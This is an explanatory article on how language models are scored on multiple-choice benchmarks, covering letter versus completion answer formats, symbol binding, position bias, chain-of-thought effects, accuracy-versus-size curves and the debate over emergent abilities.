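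Model size alone does not determine which models can use the letter format. Five of the eight models near chance have about 7 billion parameters, while StableLM2, with 1.6 billion, scored 50.6%. In a larger set of results from Gu and colleagues, Qwen2-0.5B, with only half a billion, scored 48.4% in the letter format.

The amount of training seems to matter more. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on part of MMLU throughout its training. Its completion score was informative early, but its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens. The letter score then rose well above the completion score, which leveled off. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) notes that models below about 2 billion parameters often struggle with the letter format, and that the small model SmolLM2 rose above 25% on MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens. Later training on instructions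 can also teach the format. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, which had relatively little initial training, improved markedly on MMLU at that stage, while models already trained on more than 10 trillion tokens gained little or nothing.

The completion format understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge in the letter format but 69.0% in the completion format, where its error rate was about five times as high. The exceptions are HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the task is to choose the natural continuation of a text. Llama 3 70B did slightly better on both in the completion format.

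Published scores often omit the format. Llama 3 8B scores 78.6% on ARC-Challenge in Meta's documentation but 60.2% on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Both call the test "25-shot ARC-Challenge", meaning the prompt includes 25 worked examples, but Meta used the letter format and Hugging Face used the completion format. Small changes to the prompt matter much less. When Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation or some of the worked examples for five models, the average score over all versions stayed within 1.4 points of the original.

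One recommendation is to run every model in both formats and report the better score. Yauney and Mimno's reasoning implies that this gives a model that guesses at random two chances to score well, but on ARC-Challenge this raises its score by only about 0.7 percentage points on average.

### From choosing an answer to naming its letter

In the letter format, a model has to work out the answer and then find the letter that goes with it, a step researchers call *symbol binding*. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolates this step with a task that requires no outside knowledge. A typical item states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink under the letters A to D. Every model tested always answered correctly when it could reply with the color itself. Some still failed to give the right letter, so the format must have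 caused those failures. Many others gave the right letter almost every time but did much worse on MMLU, so the questions themselves caused their mistakes there.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also used the color task to find when a model learns to bind answer letters to answers. They tested copies of OLMo 7B saved at different points in its training. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though some of those copies still did poorly on harder tests.

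They then looked for the place inside the model where the letter is settled. A language model of this type has a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text, and the last hidden state at the last position determines the next token. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a technique called activation patching:

1. They ran a question that the model answered correctly with A.
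2. They moved the correct option so that the right letter was B, ran the question again and saved the hidden states.
3. They reran the first version, but at one layer they replaced the hidden state at the last position with the saved one.

If the replaced state already contains the choice of letter, the answer changes from A to B. In OLMo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, replacing the state changed the answer to the color task at layer 24 but not at earlier layers. Most of the effect came from one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The following layers raised the probability of the chosen letter.

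When the answer choices were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. It switched to the right labels only at layer 29. This may be why some models do worse with unfamiliar labels.

Because these experiments changed only the last position, they could not show whether the model had chosen an option earlier. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using items from ARC-Easy. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state which option the model will choose. They then shuffled the labels but kept the option texts in the same order, so the second option might be labeled D. Just after the last option, the probe could predict the chosen text from the middle layers, but not its letter. Near the point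 where the model answers, it could predict the letter but no longer the text. This suggests that the model picks an option first and then looks up its letter.

The evidence that the early state controls the answer is weaker. When Wong and colleagues transplanted the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, the answer hardly changed if they did so just after the last option, but changed strongly if they did so right before the answer letter. In another test, they transplanted a signal of whether an option was correct. This had more effect when they matched options by letter than by text, so the early state may already contain something tied to the label. Both of their models can use the letter format, so the study does not show which step fails in a model that cannot.

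### How rotating the options exposes a favorite letter

A model that cannot match each letter to its answer option still has to give a letter, and it may give the same one every time. GPT-2 models tend to answer A when the prompt contains no worked examples. A model that always gives the same letter scores 25% on a four-option test with a balanced answer key, which is also the expected score from random guessing.

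To tell them apart, an evaluator can ask every question four times, with the correct option under a different letter each time. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that three imaginary models would have:

| Model | Correct option at A | at B | at C | at D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Always answers A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Knows 40% of the answers, otherwise says A | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 55 |

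Averaging over the four positions works like a balanced answer key, and correcting the last model's 55% for guessing gives 40%, the share of questions it can solve. But the first two models have the same average, so an evaluator who wants to detect a preference for one position has to look at the four scores separately.

Changing the option labels helps show whether a model favors the letter A or the first place in the list. If the model still picks the first option when the labels are 1 to 4, it favors the position. Rotating the options can't separate the two preferences, because A always comes first. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran each question as 12 prompts, using three sets of labels with the correct option in each of the four positions, and reported the average for the worst set of labels. Gu and colleagues decided that even the four rotations were not worth the extra computing. Their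 tests have roughly balanced answer keys, and the completion format has no letters to prefer.

### Questions that need all the options in view

A different weakness of the completion format is that some questions make little sense when the model sees only one option at a time. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the ARC questions, and it classified 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set as hard to answer without seeing the other options. No human ratings support these figures.

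Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC-Challenge when it saw each option separately and 93% when it saw all of them together. Questions that require comparing the options probably explain much of this difference, but not all of it. They make up 31% of the items, so raising accuracy on them from the 25% expected from guessing to 100% would add 23 points to the total score, less than the actual increase of 29.

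Showing all the options also shrank the gap between the Easy and Challenge Sets, by a factor of up to six. Borchmann concludes that the Challenge Set seemed hard mainly because of how researchers tested it. The results from Gu and colleagues support this only in part. For Llama 3 70B, the gap falls from 20.6 points in the completion format to 4.0 in the letter format. But the Challenge questions are still harder for the model. It makes 2.7 times as many errors on them as on the Easy questions in the letter format (6.3% against 2.3%), compared with about three times as many in the completion format (31.0% against 10.4%). The gap in points is small largely because both letter-format scores are close to 100%. The weaker Llama 2 13B still has a gap of 18 points in the letter format.

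Changing the format has also exaggerated progress. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC-Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gain of 35.5 points. Borchmann reran both models and inferred from the scores that, between the two reports, Meta had started showing the model all the options at once. When both models are tested the same way, the gain is 7 points if they are shown one option at a time and 12 points if they are shown all of them.

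Borchmann recommends showing all the options in nearly every multiple-choice test. This works well for strong models, but it would produce almost only chance scores for the eight weakest models in the *OLMES* comparison. Testing both with and without the options shown is therefore better when a study includes very small or partly trained models.

### Written reasoning before the answer

Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting. In 2022 its developers reported that it helped only models of about 100 billion parameters and lowered the scores of most models under 10 billion. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, using 29 current and older open, instruction-trained models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. They compared models in eight series, where the models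 within each series differed only in size. The smallest model lost accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting in zero to three of the eight series, depending on the test and the comparison.

On MATH-500, a free-response set of competition problems, the median model scored 22% when it had to answer at once and 77% with written reasoning. Across 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found that reasoning raised accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B, although it made models worse on some tasks. Base models may not benefit. Gu and colleagues found that several prompts for written reasoning raised the MMLU scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but slightly lowered those of its base model.

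A legal test gave the opposite result. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, Vaddi (2026) gave nine models five-option questions about which legal ruling fits a court opinion. Written reasoning lowered the scores of seven models by 9 to 37 points, raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score by 19 points, and barely changed the score of Nemotron-9B, which was already near the chance score of 20%. Vaddi suggests that most of the models lost track of the answer format while they reasoned.

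The marking program may have caused part of the drop in accuracy. When a reply mentioned several options, the program recorded the first one, and replies were limited to 512 tokens. A model that discussed the options in order and chose the last one would often have received no credit. Without a second marking by a more careful program, we can't tell from these results how much the reasoning itself got worse.

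Ariel and colleagues marked each model's replies twice. A strict program accepted only answers inside a box, as the prompt required, and a lenient one also looked for answers elsewhere in the reply. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, the median gain from written reasoning over an immediate answer was 11 points with strict marking and 24 with lenient marking. People checked a sample of the replies that only the lenient program accepted and judged 98% of them correct. Large models have this problem too. When asked for just the answer to grade-school math problems, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually left out the box, and it scored 11% with strict marking and 40% with lenient marking.

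Accuracy without written reasoning can be hard to measure, because many models reason even when the prompt tells them not to. Ariel and colleagues asked for only the final answer, but 43% of the replies to the math questions still ran past 16 tokens. Most of these long replies contained some reasoning. On MATH-500, the long replies were correct 38% of the time. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens, accuracy on the same questions was 18%.

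The models also gave long replies more often on harder questions. For every 10-point increase in the share of other models that got a math question wrong, the odds of a long reply rose by 11%. A test that asks for direct answers may therefore measure mostly immediate answers on easy questions but more reasoned ones on hard questions. Accuracy would then appear to fall less steeply with difficulty than it does when models have to answer immediately.

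## How accuracy changes with model size

When two models differ mainly in size, the larger one nearly always scores higher on a multiple-choice test, and the largest models now score far above chance on most such tests. But this doesn't show that every model above a certain size beats chance, which would require the effect to hold across model families, repeated training runs, all subjects and more than one answer format. The evidence is good for model families and weaker for the rest. In 2020 a model with 13 billion parameters scored 26% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25% on average. In 2026 every model in one study, including commercial ones, scored roughly at chance on a puzzle that asks which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third.

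### GPT-3 on MMLU in 2020

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 in the letter format, with up to five worked examples in each prompt. Only the largest was well above 25%:

| Model size | Humanities | Social science | STEM | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
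| 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Because MMLU has so many questions, the 2.7- and 13-billion-parameter models score statistically significantly above chance, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model does not. The difference hardly matters, because the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 26.0% drops to only 1.3% after correction for guessing.

The social science scores of the two smallest models, 30.9% and 21.6%, are stranger. Both are too far from the 25% expected from guessing to be luck, since the standard error would be 1.4 points even if this part of the test had only 1,000 questions. Knowledge probably doesn't explain them, because the smallest model did best of the three. Each model may have favored certain answer letters that happened to be correct more or less often than average in those subjects.

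The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy also varied widely between subjects. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so scores from 17% to 33% on them are consistent with guessing. The model therefore clearly beat chance on MMLU as a whole, but not in every subject.

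Even then, accuracy depended on more than model size. UnifiedQA, a model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, more than the largest GPT-3. Its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%. UnifiedQA generated its answers as text, and the evaluators picked the option that overlapped most with each answer. The smaller GPT-3 models had to give the letter of an option, which may explain some of their chance-level scores. Gu and colleagues later measured 31.1% on MMLU in the completion format for Pythia-1B, which is smaller than any of these GPT-3 models.

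### Two sizes from the same family

The table uses results from Gu and colleagues to compare pairs of models. The models in each pair come from the same family, which removes many of the differences in training, and were tested in the same format. The MMLU column gives scores in whichever format worked better, which was the same for both models in each pair.

| Family | Sizes | ARC-Challenge, completion | ARC-Challenge, letter | MMLU |
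|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1B → 6.7B | 31.4 → 44.6 | 24.1 → 26.6 | 31.1 → 37.7 |
| OLMo | 1B → 7B | 38.6 → 46.4 | 25.3 → 27.2 | 33.4 → 40.5 |
| Llama 2 | 7B → 13B | 54.2 → 56.2 | 52.6 → 67.3 | 46.2 → 55.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8B → 70B | 57.1 → 69.0 | 79.3 → 93.7 | 66.6 → 79.8 |

The larger model scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Nine of the gains are between 6 and 15 points. The other three are 2.5 points or less, which could be due to chance on a test of 1,172 items. These are the letter-format gains for Pythia and OLMo and the completion-format gain for Llama 2.

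How much accuracy improves with model size depends on the answer format. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised Llama 2's accuracy by 2 points in the completion format and by almost 15 in the letter format. If an evaluator reports only the better score for each model, as Gu and colleagues recommend, accuracy rises from 54.2% in the completion format to 67.3% in the letter format. Part of that gain therefore comes from the change of format.

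Larger models also score higher in newer model families. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 16 points higher on ARC-Challenge questions than the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B.

### How training data lets a smaller model win

Size predicts accuracy less reliably across model families. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 50.6% on ARC-Challenge in the letter format, while Pythia-6.7B's best score was 44.6%, in the completion format. StableLM2 also scored higher when both models used the completion format, by 47.3% to 44.6%. Two models of the same size can differ more than two sizes of the same family. OLMo-7B-0424 scored about 20 points higher than the original OLMo-7B, each in its better format.

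These models differ in several ways at once, so they don't show what caused the gaps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) isolates one cause, the choice of training text. The researchers compared web documents with example questions from a test, ranked the documents by similarity, and trained a model on the top tenth of the text. They repeated this for ten tests. Every model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens, so size and training compute were the same throughout. Some of the results, in percent:

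| Training text chosen to resemble | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (guess the last word of a passage) | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 27.0 | 41.8 |
| HellaSwag (continue a text) | 28.7 | 40.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| MMLU | 53.0 | 47.2 |
| All ten tests together | 48.9 | 49.7 |

The selection of training text alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU accuracy from near chance to 53%. A model of the same size reached 54.6% without this selection, but only after training on ten times as many tokens.

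To check whether the selected documents contained the test questions, the researchers compared training with and without a filter that removed text overlapping with the tests. The average score over all ten tests changed by only 0.2 points. The evidence is less reassuring on whether the models became more capable in general or only better at these tests. In a longer training run, a model whose text was chosen to match the ten tests scored 44.2% on 39 other tests, compared with 46.4% for a model whose text was chosen to match those 39 and 46.3% for one trained on a general selection of good web text. Part of a small model's high ARC score may therefore come from training text that suits ARC.

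The same study trained ten models on one dataset, each with different starting weights and a different document order, and used the spread of their scores to judge which differences were meaningful. Such repeated runs are rare because they are expensive. On MMLU, the model trained on MMLU-like text scored more than one standard deviation above all the others.

### The accuracy curve

If only size changes, accuracy on a multiple-choice test tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It stays near the chance score for small models, rises, and levels off near a maximum. A common formula for this is

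$$\text{accuracy}=c+(A-c)\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\log_{10}N-\log_{10}N_0)}}$$

where $N$ is the model size. The fraction on the right is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The other four letters are parameters:

- $c$ is the floor, the accuracy of a model that has learned nothing useful for the test. It is usually set to the chance score.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the accuracy of an extremely large model. It can be below 100% because some items have wrong or ambiguous answer keys.
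- $N_0$ is the midpoint, the size at which accuracy is halfway between the floor and the ceiling.
- $s$ is the steepness, which determines how quickly accuracy rises around the midpoint.

Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint of 7 billion parameters and a steepness of 3. The curve then gives these scores:

| Model size | Logistic function | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
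| 70 million | 0.002 | 25.2% |
| 700 million | 0.047 | 28.3% |
| 7 billion | 0.500 | 60.0% |
| 70 billion | 0.953 | 91.7% |
| 700 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% |

Each model is ten times the size of the one before, but accuracy rises by about 3, 32, 32 and 3 points. Someone who tested only the first two models, or only the last two, might conclude that size makes little difference. The 700-million model scores above the guessing floor, but detecting this takes a test with many items. A true accuracy of 28.3% would usually give a significant result on the 1,172 items of ARC-Challenge, but usually not on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond.

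Each of the following examples changes one of the curve's parameters and keeps the others fixed. With ten answer options, the floor is 10%, and the 700-million-parameter model scores 14%, while the 70-billion-parameter model still scores 91%. Lowering the ceiling to 85% reduces the score at the midpoint from 60% to 55%. If the steepness is doubled to 6, nearly all of the rise occurs between 700 million and 70 billion parameters.

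Many researchers put training compute on the horizontal axis instead of model size, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve of this kind to HellaSwag scores, with the floor fixed at 25%. Better training text moves the midpoint of such a curve to the left. The study of training text found that models trained on its selected text matched those trained on unselected text with 4.7 times less compute on average. If the example above had compute on its axis, dividing the midpoint by 4.7 would raise the score at the old midpoint from 60% to 87%. The reduction in compute ranged from 1.8 times on WinoGrande to 10.4 times on ARC-Easy, so one training set can shift the curves for different tests by very different amounts.

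The answer format also changes the curve. If we set the floor to 25% and the ceiling to 100%, two scores are enough to calculate the rest of the curve, though not to test whether it fits. For the two Llama 3 models on ARC-Challenge, the midpoint is about 2 billion parameters with the letter format and about 21 billion with the completion format. A statement such as "models need 2 billion parameters to get halfway on this test" therefore means little unless the answer format is given.

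The smoothest curves come from experiments that hold nearly everything except model size constant. Bu and colleagues trained models of different sizes with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters and the same kind of schedule for adjusting the weights. Their curves also fit ARC, OpenBookQA and several other tests, with a few exceptions, such as one 1.5-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy. Models from different companies will scatter much more widely around any curve based on size alone.

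### Measuring the floor

Setting the floor to the chance score assumes that a model with no useful knowledge guesses uniformly, but a real model may not. In the completion format, such a model will assign higher probability to common wording, so it will score above 25% if the correct answers tend to have more common wording than the wrong ones, and below 25% if they tend to have less common wording.

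Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore measured the floor by training ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and averaging their scores on each multiple-choice test. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio in their main experiments, 10¹⁷ operations are enough to train a model of about 29 million parameters. They then applied the usual correction for guessing to their larger models' scores, using the measured floor in place of the chance score.

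The choice of guessing floor matters most for weak models. If a model scores 31%, its corrected accuracy is 8% with a floor of 25% and nearly 14% with a floor of 20%. For a model that scores 80%, the corrected figures are 73% and 75%.

Even tiny models learn which words are common and which tend to occur together, and this may help them answer some questions. Subtracting their score, the measured floor, removes that small amount of real learning along with the effects of wording and length. The measured floor is a good starting point for a curve, but showing that a model does better than random guessing still requires comparing its score with the chance score.

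Scores near the floor are also noisy. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted curves to predict larger models, they left out all runs less than five points above it, because those runs varied more and disturbed the fit. Such a curve describes how accuracy rises once a model is clearly above chance, and says less about where the rise begins. (How well these curves forecast the scores of larger models is a separate matter.)

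Their data also support the S shape. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, accuracy rose faster and faster at low compute, then more and more slowly at high compute. A simple power law for accuracy can't describe both patterns, so they applied one to the logarithm of accuracy instead.

### Size and data in one formula

Krajewski and colleagues fitted another formula that treats size and data separately, which helps explain how StableLM2 could beat a model four times its size:

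$$-\ln Q'=\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

$Q'$ is the accuracy corrected with the measured floor, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted for each test. The left side is 0 for a perfect score and grows as accuracy falls. The first term on the right is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too little training text.

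Suppose the size term and the data term are both 0.4 for a model on a four-option test. Then $-\ln Q'$ is 0.8, which gives a corrected accuracy of 45% and a raw score of 59%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a model ten times larger has half the size term, and its score rises to 66%. Further increases in size raise the score by less and less, because the data term stays at 0.4. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text would score only 75%. The ten-times-larger model would also reach 75% if it were trained on enough additional text to halve the data term.

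These numbers are invented, but in general a large model trained on little text can perform worse than a small one trained on a lot. The formula has no term for text quality, which was constant within each fit, but the experiments with selected documents show that quality can matter as much as the amount of text.

### Children's tests and mental rotation

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested how accuracy changes with model size in current models that accept images as well as text, using tasks designed for children aged 5 to 12. The models included five open families, from SmolVLM 2 with 256 million parameters to InternVL 3.5 with 38 billion, and three commercial models: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind (what the people in a story believe or feel), matrix reasoning (completing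 a pattern of pictures) and mental rotation. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in different orders.

Accuracy rose with model size, approximately following a logistic curve in the logarithm of size. This trend also broadly held within model families. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates because their weights are not public. Models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics. In one analysis, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics item correctly.

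Model size made no visible difference to accuracy on mental rotation. Each item shows a shape and two candidates, one rotated and the other a mirror image, so random guessing would score 50% on average. All the models, from the smallest to the commercial ones, scored about 50%.

Some models scored higher in the preliminary experiments, but a preference for one answer position could explain their scores. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning each scored 59.0%, exactly what a model would get by always choosing the same position. The best result was 62.7%, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B with several attempts per question. The percentages fit a set of 83 items, so this would be 52 correct answers. That is significantly better than guessing with a 50% chance on every item, with a p-value of about 1%, but the p-value rose to 18% when Tan and colleagues allowed for the model's preference for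 one position.

Children can solve these items, and Tan and colleagues point to special-purpose vision networks that succeed at mental rotation. The weakness is therefore more likely in how these models process images than in the items, and adding parameters did not fix it. An average over all six tasks would not show this weakness, because it would still rise smoothly with size.

Prompts also made a large difference in the preliminary experiments. Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters scored between 28% and 57% on the four-option mathematics items, depending on the prompt. A request to reason step by step gave the highest score, but similar requests lowered the model's scores on vocabulary and sentence understanding. With the standard prompt for sentence understanding, the 0.8-billion model scored 36% and the 2-billion model 52%. But both scored 43.4% when the smaller model had its best prompt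 and the larger model had its worst. An evaluator who used a different prompt for each model could therefore find no difference between them.

### Law exams with sixteen options

Guessing produces a lower score on a test with more options, so weak models' scores better reflect their ability. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from law exams at the University of Zurich. Each question gives several legal statements, and each option names a combination of them. Only one option is right, so with 16 options the chance score is 6.25%. The table shows accuracy in percent for model families with at least two sizes. The two Llama models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3.

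| Family | Sizes | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8B → 70B | 7.5 → 11.7 | 1 → 6 |
| Llama 3 | 8B → 70B | 12.4 → 26.1 | 7 → 21 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B → 27B | 14.9 → 14.6 | 9 → 9 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B → 120B | 22.7 → 29.7 | 18 → 25 |
| Qwen3 | 8B → 14B → 32B | 24.8 → 26.3 → 30.3 | 20 → 21 → 26 |

Accuracy rises with size in four of the five families. The exception is Gemma 3, where the larger model has more than twice the parameters but did no better. The two scores differ by 0.3 points, much less than the standard error of about 1.1 points, so there is no sign that either model is more accurate.

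Apertus-8B scored 1.2 points above chance, about one and a half standard errors, and is the only model in the table that is hard to distinguish from random guessing. The Llama 3.1 model with the same number of parameters scored twice the chance level. Qwen3-8B scored four times that level, close to Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, but the two differ in how they answer as well as in size. Fan and colleagues class the Qwen3 models as reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The highest scores were 52.5% for GPT-5.2 and 52.4% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Both models date from around the start of 2026, so current models may do better.

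A model's margin above chance also depends on the number of answer options. Fan and colleagues gave seven models the same 385 questions, each with five statements and options that were combinations of those statements, and varied only the number of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with four options and 36% with 32. After correcting for guessing, the scores were 58% and 34%, so most of the gap remained. With four options, a model that can reliably judge two or three of the statements can often rule out every wrong combination. With 32 options, every possible combination is listed, so the model has to judge all five statements correctly. A model that judged each statement independently with 81% accuracy would get only about 35% of the questions right.

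Every group of models did worse when a question asked which statements were incorrect rather than which were correct. On questions asking for the incorrect statements, the small models as a group scored about the same as random guessing.

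## Why accuracy can stay at chance and then rise

On MMLU, GPT-3 stayed near chance up to 13 billion parameters and then did much better with 175 billion. The extra parameters of the 13-billion model probably helped, because language models usually get steadily better at predicting text as they grow. There is good evidence for two explanations of the flat stretch. One is that accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, so the correct answers can become much more probable without raising accuracy. The other is that some abilities appear suddenly in the model itself, not just in the score.

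### From a probability to a mark

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score from start to finish. They ran five families of models, including copies saved during training, on twelve tests. For every item, they measured how closely each quantity in the calculation followed training compute, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the quantity rises whenever compute does. The calculation has four steps:

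1. The evaluator records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of all the text it could produce. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the items.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself. This keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlation stays the same.
3. The evaluator divides this probability by the total for all the listed options, which gives the correct option's *share*. Only about 40% of the items still had a correlation above 0.75.
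4. The item counts as correct if the correct option has the largest share. The mark is 1 or 0 however close the result was, and the correlation falls again.

In symbols, if $P(o)$ is the probability of option $o$, the share in step 3 is

$$\text{share of the correct option}=\frac{P(\text{correct option})}{\sum_{o} P(o)}$$

Step 3 weakens the link with compute because it brings in the distractors, whose probabilities also change as models improve. The mineral question from ARC, with luster as the right answer, shows how this works. The probabilities below are invented:

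| Model | Luster | Hardness | Mass | Weight | Luster's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Medium | 2% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 16.7% | 0 |
| Large | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 40% | 1 |

The probability of "luster", the correct answer, doubles from the small model to the medium one, but the medium model still answers incorrectly. The probability doubles again in the large model, which answers correctly. These two improvements are equal on the logarithmic scale of step 1, but only the second changes the score. The large model is right only because the probability of "hardness" also fell, and it would still have been wrong if that probability had stayed at 7%.

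Luster's share alone would not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly either. With a share of 40%, luster is chosen if the other 60% is spread evenly over the three distractors, but not if one distractor has 50%. Only a share above one half guarantees a correct answer.

Averaging over many items does not remove the problem. Changes in the distractors' probabilities don't cancel out the way random measurement errors tend to, because their effect on the mark is so uneven. Moving some probability from "mass" to "weight" makes no difference if both stay far below "luster", but loses the whole mark if it lifts "weight" above "luster". To forecast accuracy, a researcher would therefore need to forecast the probability of every distractor on every item. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which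 might make such forecasts possible. But among items with the same probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

A test score rises gradually if individual questions change from wrong to right at many different model sizes. If all the questions require one skill that the model lacks, they can change together, and the score can rise suddenly. Answering by letter is such a skill, which may explain the delayed rise in OLMo-7B-0424's letter score on MMLU.

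### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. MMLU was one of their examples. GPT-3 models and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing on average with about 10 billion parameters or fewer, and substantially better with 70 to 280 billion.

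Word in Context, a two-option test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the example with the most practical importance. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance when the prompt contained one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training to predict only the next token, and they suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also predicts the next token, rose above chance when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters. A chance score from the largest model available at the time was therefore poor evidence that the approach could not work.

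Wei and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy depended on more than size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the largest GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

The opposing view is that the scoring rule produces the jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) starts from a free-response task in which an answer counts only if all its tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently, it gets an answer of $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. Suppose three models of increasing size have a $p$ of 50%, 70% and 90%. On five-token answers, they score 3%, 17% and 59%. Token accuracy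 rises by 20 points each time, but the score rises by 14 points and then by 42, which looks like a jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines GPT-3's arithmetic. Accuracy on longer answers rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. Testing on more questions showed that even the small models got a few answers right. A model with an accuracy of 0.1% would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

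"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" takes its main evidence on multiple-choice tests from BIG-Bench. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a rule that gives credit when the correct option gets the highest probability. This figure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two rules. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had shown sudden rises, the jumps disappeared when the tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option.

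A Brier score can improve smoothly with model size even if the models get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a two-option test, a small model that guessed at random but always gave its guess a 99% probability would be right half the time and have an average Brier score of 0.49, where lower is better. A larger model that gave both options 50% would score 0.25, though it would be no better at identifying the right answer. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together because the larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at the size where accuracy began to rise.

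Wide gaps between model sizes also make rises look more abrupt. The second-largest Chinchilla model tested on MMLU had 7 billion parameters and the largest had 70 billion. Even a smooth logistic curve can rise steeply over such a gap.

### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal states.

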